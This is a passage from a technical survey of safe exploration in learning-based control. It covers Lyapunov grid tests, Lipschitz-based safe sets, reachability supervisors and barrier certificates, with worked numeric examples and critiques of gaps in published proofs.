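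The learner again checks a grid. Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and a grid point p passes if

U_n(p, π(p)) < v(p) − L_Δv · τ, where L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

To see why this margin is large enough, take any state x and let p be its nearest grid point. The change in v from x splits into three parts:

v(f(x, π(x))) − v(x) = [v(f(p, π(p))) − v(p)] + [v(f(x, π(x))) − v(f(p, π(p)))] + [v(p) − v(x)].

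- The grid test makes the first bracket smaller than −L_Δv · τ.
- In the second bracket, the states differ by at most τ and the actions by at most L_π τ, so the inputs to f differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next states then differ by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and v differs by at most L_v L_f (L_π + 1)τ.
- The third bracket is at most L_v τ.

The upper bounds on the second and third brackets add up to L_Δv · τ, so the total is negative and v falls from x as well.

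This argument requires the learner to have checked p. The theorem requires it to check only the grid points inside V(c), but a state near the edge of V(c) may have its nearest grid point just outside. The learner can fix this by also checking those outside points.

Suppose the dynamics are f(x, u) = x + u and the policy is π(x) = −x/2, so each step halves the distance to the goal at 0. Then L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, which gives L_Δv = 2 × 1 × 1.5 + 2 = 5. With τ = 0.01, the margin is 0.05. Grid points can be 0.02 apart, so 101 of them cover the interval from −1 to 1.

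The number of points grows quickly with the dimension. Because the distance adds up the differences in all coordinates, the spacing also has to shrink as dimensions are added. With the same τ and the same range in every coordinate, a system with two state variables needs about 40,000 points and one with four needs about 26 billion. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention adaptive grids as a way to scale the method. They add that the check doesn't have to run in real time, since the system can keep using any certified policy in the meantime.

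### The grid test fails near the goal

Since v is never negative, a valid upper bound U_n is never negative either, so a grid point p can pass only if v(p) is greater than the margin. In the example, p² must be greater than 0.05, so no grid point with an absolute value below about 0.22 can pass, however much data the learner has. The halving controller is stable, but even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, it fails at 25 of the 101 grid points because its decrease, 0.75p², is less than 0.05 at every grid point with an absolute value up to 0.24.

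This happens for every choice of v, dynamics and policy. Some grid point p is within τ of the goal, so v(p) ≤ L_v τ. L_Δv is at least L_v, so v(p) − L_Δv · τ is at most zero, and U_n cannot be below it. Taken literally, the theorem therefore cannot certify any level set that contains p.

The 2016 condition also fails at the grid point nearest the goal. The rate v̇ is zero at the goal, so it is at least −Lτ/2 at that grid point, but the condition requires it to be below −Lτ. Without an exception for S₀, the learned region would never grow beyond S₀.

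A finer grid shrinks the failing zone but does not remove it. In the example, a grid 100 times finer reduces the zone's radius only tenfold, to about 0.022. Local Lipschitz constants help more, because x² is nearly flat around the goal. If the margin uses the slope of v near each grid point instead of the global maximum of 2, the distance from the goal beyond which the halving controller passes drops from about 0.26 to below 0.1.

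The theorem therefore depends on how the method treats the initial safe set. In the 2017 paper, this set contains state-action pairs from which an initial policy π₀ leads to the goal, and it normally includes states close to the goal. To keep these pairs certified, Berkenkamp and colleagues start their intervals for v(f(x, u)) at

(−∞, v(x) − L_Δv · τ).

At x = 0.1 in the example, this interval contains only numbers below −0.04, but v at the next state is 0.0025. The paper nevertheless states that the true value stays in the intersected intervals with probability at least 1 − δ. Once the Gaussian process's interval has narrowed around 0.0025, it no longer overlaps the initial one, so the intersection is empty and U_n is undefined.

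The 2016 appendix makes the weaker claim that v̇ is negative throughout S₀, which is true except at the goal. The 2017 appendix adds the initial set separately when it defines what an ideal learner could certify, explicitly to allow initial policies that are safe but fail the stricter test. This exception is reasonable, but the initial intervals turn it into a false statement about v, and the 2019 thesis uses the same intervals.

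The safety part of the result can survive with a separate check near the goal. For each grid point p in the failing zone, the learner can verify that

U_n(p, π(p)) + L_v L_f (L_π + 1)τ ≤ c,

which means that states near p stay in V(c) for the next step, even if v rises. In the example, the additional term is 0.03. The halving controller takes every failing grid point to a state where v is at most 0.0144, and 0.0444 is far below c = 1. From everywhere else, v falls. The system therefore never leaves V(1) and always ends up close to the goal.

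Proving convergence to the goal itself requires another argument. The initial policy π₀ converges by assumption, but the learner may have replaced it with a new policy π_n. Even if the two agree at every grid point in the initial set, they can differ slightly between grid points. One solution is to switch back to π₀ close to the goal.

*safe learning*, the code that accompanies the 2017 paper, includes a unit test on a grid of three points, −1, 0 and 1, with an initial set that contains only the goal at 0. The expected safe set is just the goal when the grid constant is large, and all three points when it is zero. In both cases the goal cannot pass a strict decrease test, so it must count as safe because it is in the initial set. This exception avoids the false intervals.

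Later work on Lyapunov functions usually treats the goal separately. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) exempts a small ball around the goal. It proves that the system still gets arbitrarily close to the goal if the ball is small enough and the learner has also found a suitable invariant set. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a program that checks properties of neural networks, also excludes a small neighbourhood of the goal for continuous-time systems.

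*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) calls this exclusion a limitation and covers the neighbourhood with a standard quadratic Lyapunov function and a bound on the nonlinear part of the dynamics. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also combines a local argument near the goal with checks around sampled states elsewhere. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) divides the check similarly and attributes the difficulty to a "vanishing margin".

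A learner that doesn't know the dynamics needs additional knowledge to make such a local argument. The 2016 paper gives one sufficient condition, which is that the rough model is stable near the goal and the unknown error has zero slope there.

### Choosing a policy and choosing what to try

A learner that can change its policy has to decide which actions the policy may use and which actions the learner may try in order to gather data. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a different set for each decision.

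The set D_n contains the state-action pairs that pass the decrease test, U_n(x, u) < v(x) − L_Δv · τ. The learner finds the largest level c for which some policy π keeps (x, π(x)) in D_n at every grid point x in V(c). This gives a new policy π_n and its certified region V(c_n).

The set S_n contains the state-action pairs (x, u) that the learner may try. Both x and the next state must be in V(c_n), and the learner ensures the latter by requiring U_n(x, u) ≤ c_n. The action is allowed to increase v, because π_n can bring the system back afterwards.

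Suppose the learner in the example knows the dynamics exactly and has c_n = 0.25, so the region extends from −0.5 to 0.5. At x = 0.3, the decrease test requires the square of the next state to be below 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, so the next state must be within 0.2 of the goal. D_n therefore contains the actions between −0.5 and −0.1. For S_n, the next state only has to be within 0.5 of the goal, so the learner may try any action from −0.8 to 0.2. It may try 0.1, for example, which takes it to 0.4, but its policy may not use that action at 0.3.

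The learner samples the pair in S_n with the widest interval for v at the next state, then updates the model and recomputes both sets. More accurate predictions lower U_n, which can add pairs to D_n and enlarge the region.

For their exploration theorem, Berkenkamp and colleagues use more cautious versions of both sets. A new pair z′ joins D_n only if some pair z = (x, u) in the previous S_n satisfies

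U_n(z) − v(x) + L_Δv · d(z, z′) < −L_Δv · τ.

Similarly, the learner adds z′ to S_n only if its state is in V(c_n) and some earlier pair z satisfies U_n(z) + L_v L_f · d(z, z′) ≤ c_n. These rules let the safe sets grow step by step from pairs the learner has already certified, as in SafeOpt.

Growing the region can require a much larger decrease in v than the basic grid test does. In the example, neighbouring grid points are 0.02 apart, so certifying an action at a new state requires v to decrease by more than 0.05 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.15 at the old one. If the initial set extends only to 0.3, even an action that jumps straight to the goal decreases v by at most 0.09, so the learner can never certify a new state. This happens even though the halving controller passes the basic grid test at the next point, 0.32. With τ = 0.002, the required decrease falls to 0.03 and the region can grow.

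The false initial intervals also affect S_n. If v falls under the initial policy, they can understate v at the next state by up to 0.05, and the rule then lets the learner move correspondingly further from known pairs. In this example, the global constant L_v = 2 is conservative enough to offset the error, but the proof does not guarantee this in general.

### The exploration theorem

The main theorem of the 2017 paper compares the learner with an oracle. The oracle starts from the same initial set, uses the same Lipschitz constants and finds the best policy in each round. It can learn v(f(x, u)) to within ε for any pair it may safely try. The theorem requires the unknown error in the model to have an RKHS norm of at most B and uses

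β_n = B + 4σ √(γ_n + 1 + log(1/δ)),

where σ here bounds the measurement noise and γ_n is again the most information that the measurements could carry. With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem guarantees three things:

1. V(c_n) lies inside the true region of attraction of π_n.
2. Every pair in S_n leads to a state in that true region.
3. After enough measurements, S_n contains everything that the oracle with error ε could certify, and nothing that an oracle with perfect knowledge could not.

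Statement 1 follows from the decrease test, so it needs the separate treatment near the goal. Statement 2 makes the experiments safe, because the learner may try an unusual action once and then switch to π_n. For a pair in S_n, the upper bound from an earlier pair z and the Lipschitz constants together show that v at the new next state is at most c_n.

The proof of statement 3 follows the convergence proof for SafeOpt, with the oracle's rule in place of R_ε.

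What counts as "everything" depends on the constants and the grid. In the example where the region could not grow beyond 0.3, the oracle could not expand it either, so the learner satisfied the theorem without certifying any new states.

The bound on the number of measurements n has the form

n/(β_n² γ_n) ≥ C q (m + 1) L_v²/ε²,

where q is the number of state variables, m is the number of pairs that the oracle with perfect knowledge can certify, and C depends on the noise. The published theorem puts L_v² in the denominator, and so does the thesis. The paper's own intermediate results put it in the numerator, which must be right, because a steeper v turns the same uncertainty about the next state into a wider interval. With L_v = 2, the published version asks for a value 16 times too small.

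Statement 3 also assumes that the learner can reach any state in V(c_n) to take a measurement, which is a strong assumption for a system with momentum. Suppose the widest interval is at a pendulum angle of 15 degrees and a speed of 40 degrees per second away from upright. The learner needs a sequence of actions that brings the pendulum to that state without leaving V(c_n), and it does not know the dynamics well enough to compute one with certainty.

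Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable states limit any practical exploration scheme. They suggest exploring in any way that reduces uncertainty and switching to π_n when the next action might leave the region. This keeps the learner safe, but it may never reach the measurement it needs. The 2016 paper suggests measuring only in the part of the region that the learner can reach safely. The first two statements do not depend on the assumption, but without it the learner may stop short of the oracle.

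### The simulated pendulum

Finding the policy with the largest certified region is intractable in general, so Berkenkamp and colleagues instead improved the policy by gradient descent on the expected cost, with a penalty where the decrease test fails, and then found the largest level set that passes the test under the new policy. If the certified region shrinks, the learner can return to the previous policy. It may also try only actions close to the current policy, since measurements from other actions are unlikely to enlarge the region.

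They tested the algorithm on an inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to bring it back upright beyond a certain angle. The rough model was linear, underestimated the mass and ignored friction, so the first controller pushed too weakly and worked only in a small region. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still inside the true region of attraction. The new policy performed far better than the first, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

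For v, they used the estimated future cost under the policy. Their explanation of why this should work omits discounting, although the experiment discounts future costs. If v(x) = r + γ · v(next state), where r is the cost of the current step and γ is the discount factor, then v falls only when r > (1 − γ) · v(x). With γ = 0.98, each step must cost more than 2% of the total discounted future cost. The method stays safe even if v is a poor choice, because the grid test would fail and the learner would certify a smaller region.

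The program also certified pairs directly with the Gaussian process intervals instead of expanding from known pairs with the Lipschitz constants. This loses the comparison with the oracle. Safety still holds if the intervals are valid everywhere, because the direct test for S_n shows that the next state is in V(c_n) and the grid margin covers the states between grid points. Using local Lipschitz constants for v is also harmless if they are valid for all the states they cover.

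Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 instead of using the theoretical intervals, which were too cautious for efficient learning. They say that this gives a high-probability decrease condition for each state, "rather than jointly over the state space". A region of attraction needs the joint condition, because the system can escape if v rises at even one state.

β = 2 is not necessarily too small. With σ = 0.1, γ_n = 10 and δ = 0.05, the second term in the formula for β is about 1.5, so 2 would be enough if B were at most 0.5. But the paper gives no such bound for the pendulum. The risk in the experiment was probably low, since errors at neighbouring states are strongly related and the L_v bound widens the intervals. Nobody can put a number on it from the proof, however.

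The paper says that the practical algorithm gives up the exploration guarantee but that "we retain safety guarantees", and the thesis repeats this. The statement is fair for the algorithm if the intervals are valid and the exception near the goal is correct. It is too strong for the program that controlled the pendulum, which used β = 2 without a bound on B, because no theorem in the paper covers that case. In simulation, these settings worked for one system with two state variables.

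## 2019: certifying states from Lipschitz constants alone

Bıyık and colleagues use no statistical model, so they don't need the multiplier β or a bound on an RKHS norm. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic, that the learner observes every next state exactly, and that it knows in advance how quickly the next state can change. When these assumptions hold, the learner stays safe with certainty, not just with probability 1 − δ.

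### The possible outcomes of an untried action

The method splits the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in two, with L_s for changes of state and L_a for changes of action.

Suppose the learner has seen action u′ in state x′ lead to state y′, and wants to know where action u would take it from state x. Changing the state from x′ to x moves the outcome by at most L_s · d(x, x′), and then changing the action from u′ to u moves it by at most L_a · d(u, u′). The outcome therefore lies in a ball around y′ with radius

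L_s · d(x, x′) + L_a · d(u, u′).

The set of possible outcomes, F(x, u), is the intersection of these balls over all observed transitions. It can only shrink as data arrive. If the learner has already tried u in x, F(x, u) contains only the state that resulted.

### A guaranteed way back

The method treats a state as safe if the learner can return from it to the initial safe set S₀, and it uses no safety function. The learner must use its observations and the Lipschitz constants to establish that it can return. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) used a similar definition in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They objected to the common assumption that an explorer can eventually get from any state to any other, since most physical systems would break first.

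Under this definition, a quadrotor that scrapes a wall and then returns to a hover counts as safe throughout. A designer who knows which states cause damage can exclude them from the safe set.

To enlarge a safe set S, the learner applies an expansion operator:

E(S) = S together with every x such that F(x, u) lies entirely in S for some action u.

This is SafeMDP's returnability operator with a set of possible next states in place of a single known one. The learner applies E repeatedly until the set stops growing, and this fixed point of E becomes the new safe set.

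The safety proof is by induction. A learner in S₀ has already returned. Suppose the learner can return to S₀ from every state in S, and that E adds x because F(x, u) lies in S. Since the constants are valid and the observations are exact, F(x, u) contains the true next state. Taking u therefore moves the learner into S, and it can return from there. While exploring, the learner takes an action only if every possible outcome is in the current safe set, so it never enters a state from which it cannot return.

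Errors do not build up on the way back, because the learner observes its state after each step. It needs a certified action for every state it might reach, but it does not have to predict the whole path.

### A robot in the mud

One of the paper's two simulations, Muddy Jumper, has a robot that jumps along a line. The state x is its position and the action u is the length of the jump, up to 12 in either direction. Within 3 of the centre the ground is firm and the robot lands at x + u. Further out, mud shortens the jump:

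f(x, u) = x + u · (1 − ψ(x)),

where ψ rises steadily from 0 at a distance of 3 from the centre to 1 at a distance of 9. From 9 outwards the robot cannot move at all. The initial safe set is the firm ground, from −3 to 3.

L_a is 1, since lengthening a jump by one unit carries the robot at most one unit further. L_s is 3, because if the robot starts one unit deeper in the mud, a full jump of 12 towards the centre is 12/6 = 2 units shorter, so the robot lands 1 + 2 = 3 units further out.

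Suppose the robot has jumped from 3 with u = −3 and landed at 0. The same jump from 4 must land within 3 × 1 = 3 of 0. All those positions are in S₀, so 4 is safe. The robot would land at 1.5, but the argument doesn't require knowing this. The argument also covers every position between 3 and 4, but it fails just beyond 4 because the range of possible landing positions extends past −3.

The robot still has to get to 4. If it knows that a jump of length 0 leaves it at 3, then a jump of length 1 from there must land between 2 and 4, where every position is now safe. It makes this jump and lands at 4. Then it jumps with u = −3 and lands at 1.5.

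This gives it a better ball for positions further out. From 4 + d, the jump with u = −3 is guaranteed to land within 3d of 1.5. Applying E once adds positions up to 4.83, where the ball runs from −1 to 4. Outcomes up to 4.83 are now acceptable, so applying E again adds positions up to 5.11. Each further application adds less, and the fixed point contains every position from −3 up to, but not including, 5.25.

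From 5.2, for example, the robot is guaranteed to reach firm ground in four jumps. In the worst case, the jumps take it to 5.1, 4.8, 3.9 and finally somewhere within 2.7 of the centre. With the true dynamics, it needs only two jumps. If the robot repeatedly goes to the edge of the safe set and jumps with u = −3, each new observation cuts the remaining distance between that edge and 9 by about a quarter.

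### Choosing what to try

Bıyık and colleagues want the safe set to grow as much as possible per action. Always picking the action with the largest expected growth can miss an action that is useful only as preparation for another.

To see how, suppose the robot checks only whole-number positions, and the results of jumps of length 1 within S₀ are known. Jumping from 3 with u = −3 would be useful, because landing at 0 would certify position 4. But the known result that u = −1 leads from 3 to 2 implies only that u = −3 lands between 0 and 4. Position 4 is not yet certified as safe, so the robot may not try this jump. It may try u = −2, which must land between 1 and 3. None of these outcomes would certify a new position, so the expected growth is zero. But once the robot has landed at 1, u = −3 from 3 must land between 0 and 2, so the robot may try it.

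The paper's rule favors this kind of preparation. For each possible outcome of a safe candidate action, the learner counts how many possible outcomes it could then rule out across all state-action pairs. It averages these counts, treating the candidate's possible outcomes as equally likely, and divides by the number of actions needed to carry out the experiment. If the outcomes are not equally likely, the learner may choose a poor experiment, but it stays safe.

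The agent follows the shortest path of known transitions to the state where it will experiment, so only the last action is uncertain. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that paths with several uncertain actions might be more efficient, though they are harder to optimise.

The published pseudocode has two errors that matter to anyone implementing it. The routine that picks the best action never checks that the action is safe, although the optimisation problem it is meant to solve includes this condition. The last line of the main algorithm measures distance from the state where the learner landed instead of the state where it took the action. After the jump from 3 to 0, this line would imply that u = −3 from position 0 leaves the robot at 0, when that action takes the robot to −3. Another routine in the paper has the correct formula.

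### The two simulations

Bıyık and colleagues compared their rule with three others. The first chose at random among all actions, and the second chose at random among the safe ones. The third maximised the expected growth of the safe set, and headed for the nearest edge when the expected growth was zero.

The Muddy Jumper experiment used positions from −10 to 10 and jumps from −12 to 12, both sampled at intervals of 0.2. Random jumps reduced uncertainty quickly, but the robot got stuck in the mud after only a few. Methods that took only safe actions avoided this. Maximising expected growth worked well at first, but later even random safe actions did better. The paper's rule expanded the safe set most efficiently.

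In the other simulation, Hilly Jumper, the robot can jump at most 0.3, and the slope of the ground also moves it. More than about 6.7 from the centre, the slope carries it outwards faster than it can jump back. The initial safe set runs from −1.2 to 1.2, and the largest safe set on the sampled positions runs from −6.6 to 6.6.

The paper's rule again did best, but no method found the whole safe set within 600 actions. Random jumps caused no failures here, because they were short and the slope pushed the robot back towards the centre over most of the range. They even outperformed random safe actions. The growth rule expanded the safe set to −6.2 on one side but only to 1.7 on the other. In a longer run of 2,000 actions, the robot stayed in a strip 0.1 wide near one edge from action 220 onwards.

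Muddy Jumper is the better test of safety, since ignoring the certificate led to failure. Both simulations support the rule for choosing actions. The comparison of safe set sizes is the stronger evidence for it, because the other measure, total uncertainty, is what the rule is designed to reduce. But both systems have only one state variable, and the designers could calculate the Lipschitz constants from equations they had written themselves.

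### Constants that are wrong or only locally valid

The certainty of the guarantee depends entirely on L_s and L_a. Bıyık and colleagues assume that these constants are estimated beforehand, and say that learning them during the run would make the guarantee no longer deterministic.

In Muddy Jumper, suppose the robot has made the jump from 3 to 0 and its mirror image from −3 to 0. If the safe set extends to a distance e on each side, a position x > 3 passes when L_s · (x − 3) ≤ e. The set therefore grows towards the value where e = 3 + e/L_s, which is

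e = 3L_s/(L_s − 1).

With L_s = 3, this is 4.5. With L_s = 1.2, it is 18, although the robot gets stuck at 9. The learner would then consider it safe to jump from 3 with u = 7, but the robot would land at 10 and never move again.

A constant can also be valid in one region and too small in another. On the right-hand side of Hilly Jumper, with z = x − 1.2, the next state changes with x at the rate

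15/16 + 3z²/256.

This rate grows without limit, so no global Lipschitz constant exists. The rate is 1.32 at x = 6.9, where the samples end, and about 1.85 at x = 10. The paper uses L_s = 1.4, which is valid up to about x = 7.5 and so covers every sampled position. On a real hill, the designer would need to know the local constant and the region where it holds, and the learner could certify states only inside that region.

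Knowing more about local behaviour can speed up exploration. Muddy Jumper needs L_s = 3 only because of its longest jumps. For u = −3 alone, the constant is 1.5. With that constant, the single observation from 3 to 0 would certify every position up to 5, rather than up to 4.

### Set membership identification

Control engineers had used the same kind of reasoning to build models from data. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, assume that an unknown function has a gradient no larger than γ and that the noise in each measurement is at most ε. They then consider every function consistent with the data. If the measurements are y_i at inputs w_i, the value at a new input w must lie between

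the largest of y_i − ε − γ · d(w, w_i) and the smallest of y_i + ε + γ · d(w, w_i).

With no noise and a one-dimensional state, this is an intersection of balls like F(x, u), but the two methods measure distance differently. Milanese and Novara prove that no tighter bounds follow from the same assumptions and data. They wanted an accurate model of systems such as a water heater, whereas Bıyık and colleagues use the bounds to decide which data the learner may collect. Yang and colleagues later refined the idea into a "least uncertain model".

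If no function within the assumed bounds fits the data, the bounds must be wrong. In Muddy Jumper, a learner with L_s = 1.2 would notice a contradiction after jumping with u = −3 from both 3 and 4, because the outcomes differ by 1.5 and the bound allows only 1.2. But it might jump to 10 before making that comparison.

Milanese and Novara suggest fitting an approximate model first and applying the gradient bound only to its error. For Muddy Jumper, a rough model could leave out the mud and predict x + u. Its error changes with x at a rate of at most 12/6 = 2. The model has no error for the observed jump from 3 to 0, and it predicts that the same jump from 4 lands at 1, so the true outcome must be between −1 and 3, a range of 4 instead of 6. With this range, the robot can certify every position short of 4.5 from one observation.

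In *Design of Experiments for Nonlinear System Identification*, Karimshoushtari and Novara (2020) used set membership to look for informative experiments on systems with limited inputs. Their goal is close to the uncertainty reduction in the 2019 paper.

### Noise, grids and cost

The 2019 method needs deterministic dynamics, but it can keep its deterministic guarantee under random disturbances with a known limit if the radius is enlarged to allow for them, as in set membership identification. Bıyık and colleagues say that extending the method to random disturbances would lose this guarantee, which is true when the disturbances have no upper limit. Suppose a disturbance shifts each landing by at most 0.1. The observed and future landings can each be off by that much, so the radius grows by 0.2. The jump from 3 to 0 then certifies positions up to 3.93 instead of 4.

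A single ball is not enough when the dynamics are random. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) handles unknown random dynamics on a finite set of states. The learner starts with a safe set, a specification of which actions are immediately dangerous, and "analogies" from the designer. An analogy matches the outcomes of one state-action pair with those of another and limits how much their probabilities can differ. In the paper's example, a tightrope walker practises on a low rope and transfers what it learns to the same positions on a high one. A Lipschitz ball centred on the low rope would be little help in predicting where a step on the high rope leads. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never takes a dangerous action.

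The proof for the 2019 method applies to finite sets of states and actions, but both simulated robots can land between the sampled positions. Suppose the ball for some jump runs from −3.1 to 2.9. With samples every 0.2, it contains only the sampled positions from −3 to 2.8. If these are all safe, the jump passes the safety check, although the robot could land at −3.1, which the learner has not certified. The paper includes no margin for landings between samples.

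One remedy is to make each sample represent all positions within 0.1 of it. With L_s = 3, the ball must then grow by 0.3, and it must fit inside the region that the certified samples represent. In Muddy Jumper, the jump from 3 to 0 would certify the sample at 3.8 but not the one at 4. This serves the same purpose as the grid margin of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

A finer grid needs a smaller margin but more computation. Muddy Jumper has 101 positions and 121 jumps, or 12,221 state-action pairs. To score one candidate action, the program recomputes the possible outcomes of all these pairs for every place the candidate might land. The number of states also grows during the run, because the program adds positions the robot visits that lie between the sampled ones.

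The number of states grows exponentially with the dimension, as in the Lyapunov grid test. So does the size of the safe set's boundary, which the learner has to explore piece by piece. Bıyık and colleagues note that the calculation can run in parallel and suggest combining it with model-based methods for larger systems.

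## Up to 2022: reachability, barrier functions and backup policies

A Lyapunov function shows that a system converges to a goal, and the 2019 method shows that it can return to its initial safe set, but safety can require less than either. For example, a quadrotor patrolling a room has no state to converge to, but it must not hit the floor or ceiling. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and barrier functions certify only that a system can keep satisfying its constraint. GoSafe, from 2021, lets a learner try an uncertified policy as long as it can switch to a known safe one in time.

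### The worst that can still happen

In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the designer treats safety as a game. The controller tries to keep the safety function g high, and a disturbance tries to push it low. Each state gets the value

W(x) = the lowest g that the system ever reaches from x if both sides play as well as possible.

The states with W(x) ≥ 0 form the largest set in which the controller can keep the system safe against every disturbance the designer allows for.

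Suppose g is a quadrotor's height above the floor. Full thrust slows its fall by 5 metres per second squared, and unmodelled forces can change this by up to 1.5, so in the worst case it brakes at 3.5. From a height of 1 metre and a falling speed of 2 metres per second, it needs 0.57 metres to stop, so W = 0.43. At 3 metres per second it needs 1.29 metres, so W is negative and the state is unsafe. Without the disturbance, it would stop from this speed 0.1 metres above the floor.

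*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses this value to supervise any learning algorithm. The dynamics are a known model plus an unknown, state-dependent disturbance d(x). A Gaussian process learns d from the difference between predicted and measured motion, and gives an interval for d at each state. A solver then computes W for the worst disturbance in those intervals. While W(x) > 0, the learner may take any action. Otherwise the supervisor takes the action that raises W fastest in the worst case.

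Fisac and colleagues assume Lipschitz dynamics so that each starting state has exactly one trajectory. Trajectories are continuous, so the system can leave the safe set only by crossing its boundary, where the supervisor acts. Their switching rule never uses the value of the Lipschitz constant, whereas SafeOpt uses it to determine which points pass its safety test.

Their proof also assumes that W is Lipschitz. This is true if the game ends at a fixed time, but it can fail when the game goes on forever. Suppose the state x changes at the rate x + u, the motor can only supply actions u between −0.5 and 0.5, and g = 1 − |x|. From x = 0.5, the motor can just hold the state in place, so W = 0.5. From x = 0.51, the state grows without bound whatever the motor does, so W is negative. W therefore jumps at the boundary of the safe set without passing through 0. The rule as written would still let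 the learner choose any action at x = 0.5, and the wrong one would push the state out of the safe set for good. A supervisor that switches at the boundary of the set, whatever the value of W there, avoids this problem. In the braking example, W falls continuously to zero, so the problem does not arise.

### How much of the model has to be right

The guarantee can hold even when some of the intervals are wrong. Fisac and colleagues prove that the controller can keep the system in any set W ≥ α with α ≥ 0. So a system at W = 0.43, for example, is safe if the intervals contain the true disturbance at every state where W = 0.3, even if the model is wrong closer to the floor.

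Each interval in the paper has a 95% chance of being right at any one state, but the guarantee requires the intervals to be right at every state on a level set at once. Fisac and colleagues propose estimating this joint probability from sample points. Their numerical method can handle only about 25 points at a time, and even that is slow for a flying robot.

They therefore used a local check on the quadrotor. It estimates the probability that the interval contains the disturbance at the current state, given the latest measurements, and hands control to the supervisor if this probability gets too low. Lipschitz constants determine how long such a check stays valid. If the true disturbance is inside its interval by a margin m, it stays inside for at least

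m / ((L_d + L_D) · C) seconds,

where L_d and L_D limit how fast the disturbance and its interval change with the state, and C limits how fast the state changes. With m = 0.5, both constants equal to 1 and C = 10, this is 0.025 seconds. Fisac and colleagues call the local check a "useful heuristic effort", since it does not guarantee safety for all future time.

In their first test, the quadrotor started in mid-air with all the learner's weights at zero, so it went into free fall. The supervisor applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about a minute, the quadrotor was roughly following its target. This test used a fixed disturbance bound of 1.5 metres per second squared and no Gaussian process.

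In the second test, the program computed a new model from 10 seconds of flight data. The model's uncertainty estimates were too small, so the resulting safe set was too large. The local check detected disturbances near the edge of their intervals and kept the quadrotor away from the floor until more data produced a better model. In a third test, the team switched on a fan that blew at the quadrotor. The quadrotor stayed out of the airflow with the local check but hit the ground repeatedly without it.

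The fan test is good evidence for the check, because the team ran the same scenario with and without it. The joint guarantee remains untested, since none of the flights used the calculation it depends on.

All of this also assumes that the computed W is correct. The solver works on a grid, and the supervisor looks up values from a stored table. Where W is continuous, a Lipschitz margin could cover the states between grid points, but not the solver's error at the grid points themselves. Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos (2022), in *Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods*, model this error with another Gaussian process and use its confidence to decide when to switch to the safety controller. They tested this on a simulated pursuit game. Their method replaces an unknown numerical error with a statistical estimate, which again depends on the kernel. Work on combining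 Gaussian processes with reachability analysis continues, as in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026).

Solving for W also becomes expensive quickly as state variables are added. The quadrotor model had only two, height and vertical speed.

### Barrier functions

A designer who can guess a suitable safe set does not have to solve for the largest one. A barrier function H is nonnegative inside the set and negative outside it. In discrete time, the set is forward invariant if

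H(f(x, π(x))) ≥ (1 − κ) · H(x) for every x in the set,

where κ is a number above 0 and at most 1. The right-hand side is never negative inside the set, so the next state is in the set too. With κ = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be in the set. A smaller κ also limits how quickly the system may approach the edge. For example, let H(x) = 1 − x² and κ = 0.5. At x = 0.9, H is 0.19, so it must be at least 0.095 after the step, and the next state may be as far out as 0.951. A Lyapunov function with its goal at 0 would not allow any move outwards.

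Lipschitz continuity extends this test from a grid to the states in between, just as it did for Lyapunov functions. If every state is within τ of a grid point, the left-hand side must exceed the right-hand side at each grid point by at least

(L_H L_f (L_π + 1) + (1 − κ) L_H) · τ.

For the halving controller in the earlier Lyapunov example, with τ = 0.01, this margin is 0.04. The left-hand side exceeds the right by 0.5 + 0.25x², so all 101 grid points pass, including the goal, whereas the Lyapunov test failed at 25 of them. Invariance is easier to certify than convergence because the system does not have to move closer to the goal at every state.

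Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort (2022), in *Safety-Aware Learning-Based Control of Systems with Uncertainty Dependent Constraints*, seek both properties at once for a continuous-time system whose dynamics include an unknown term d(x). The constraint also depends on d, so the learner does not know exactly which states are safe. The rate of change of H therefore involves the slope of d and the product of d with its slope. They obtain confidence intervals for both from measurements of d alone. For the product, they fit a Gaussian process to d²/2, whose slope equals that product.

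On each grid point in the region, the program checks two conditions:

- the upper bound on v̇ + K_v · v is at most −L₁τ
- the lower bound on Ḣ + K_H · H is at least L₂τ.

Here K_v and K_H are positive numbers that the designer picks, and L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants for the two expressions. As in the 2016 method, the margins and the confidence intervals depend on the bound on the RKHS norm of d.

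The theorem has two gaps. One is that the Lyapunov condition fails at the grid point nearest the goal, because v̇ + K_v · v is zero at the goal. The condition in the 2016 method fails for the same reason.

The other gap is that the program checks only states that the intervals confirm as safe, while the theorem covers all states that are actually safe. If H is actually 0.3 at the edge of the confirmed region, for example, the barrier condition allows H to fall there, so the system can move into states that the program has not checked. The short published proof does not address this. Checking every state that could still be safe would close the gap but make the test stricter. The paper works out the method for one state variable and reports no experiments, so it does not show how much the gap matters in practice.

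### Certifying from sampled runs

All the methods so far need a model or a bound that holds at every state. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, instead train a neural network b on N recorded trajectories. The function b must be at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. Over a run of length T, it must rise more slowly than

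(lowest b at an unsafe state − highest b at a starting state) / T.

If the two values are 1 and −1 and T is 10 seconds, b must rise by less than 0.2 per second, so it cannot rise from −1 to 1 in that time.

The guarantee is that, with a confidence the user chooses, the probability that a new run from the same distribution of starting states violates the condition is at most ε. This bound depends on how many of the recorded trajectories were needed to determine the final network. If 20 out of 1,000 were needed, ε is at least 2%.

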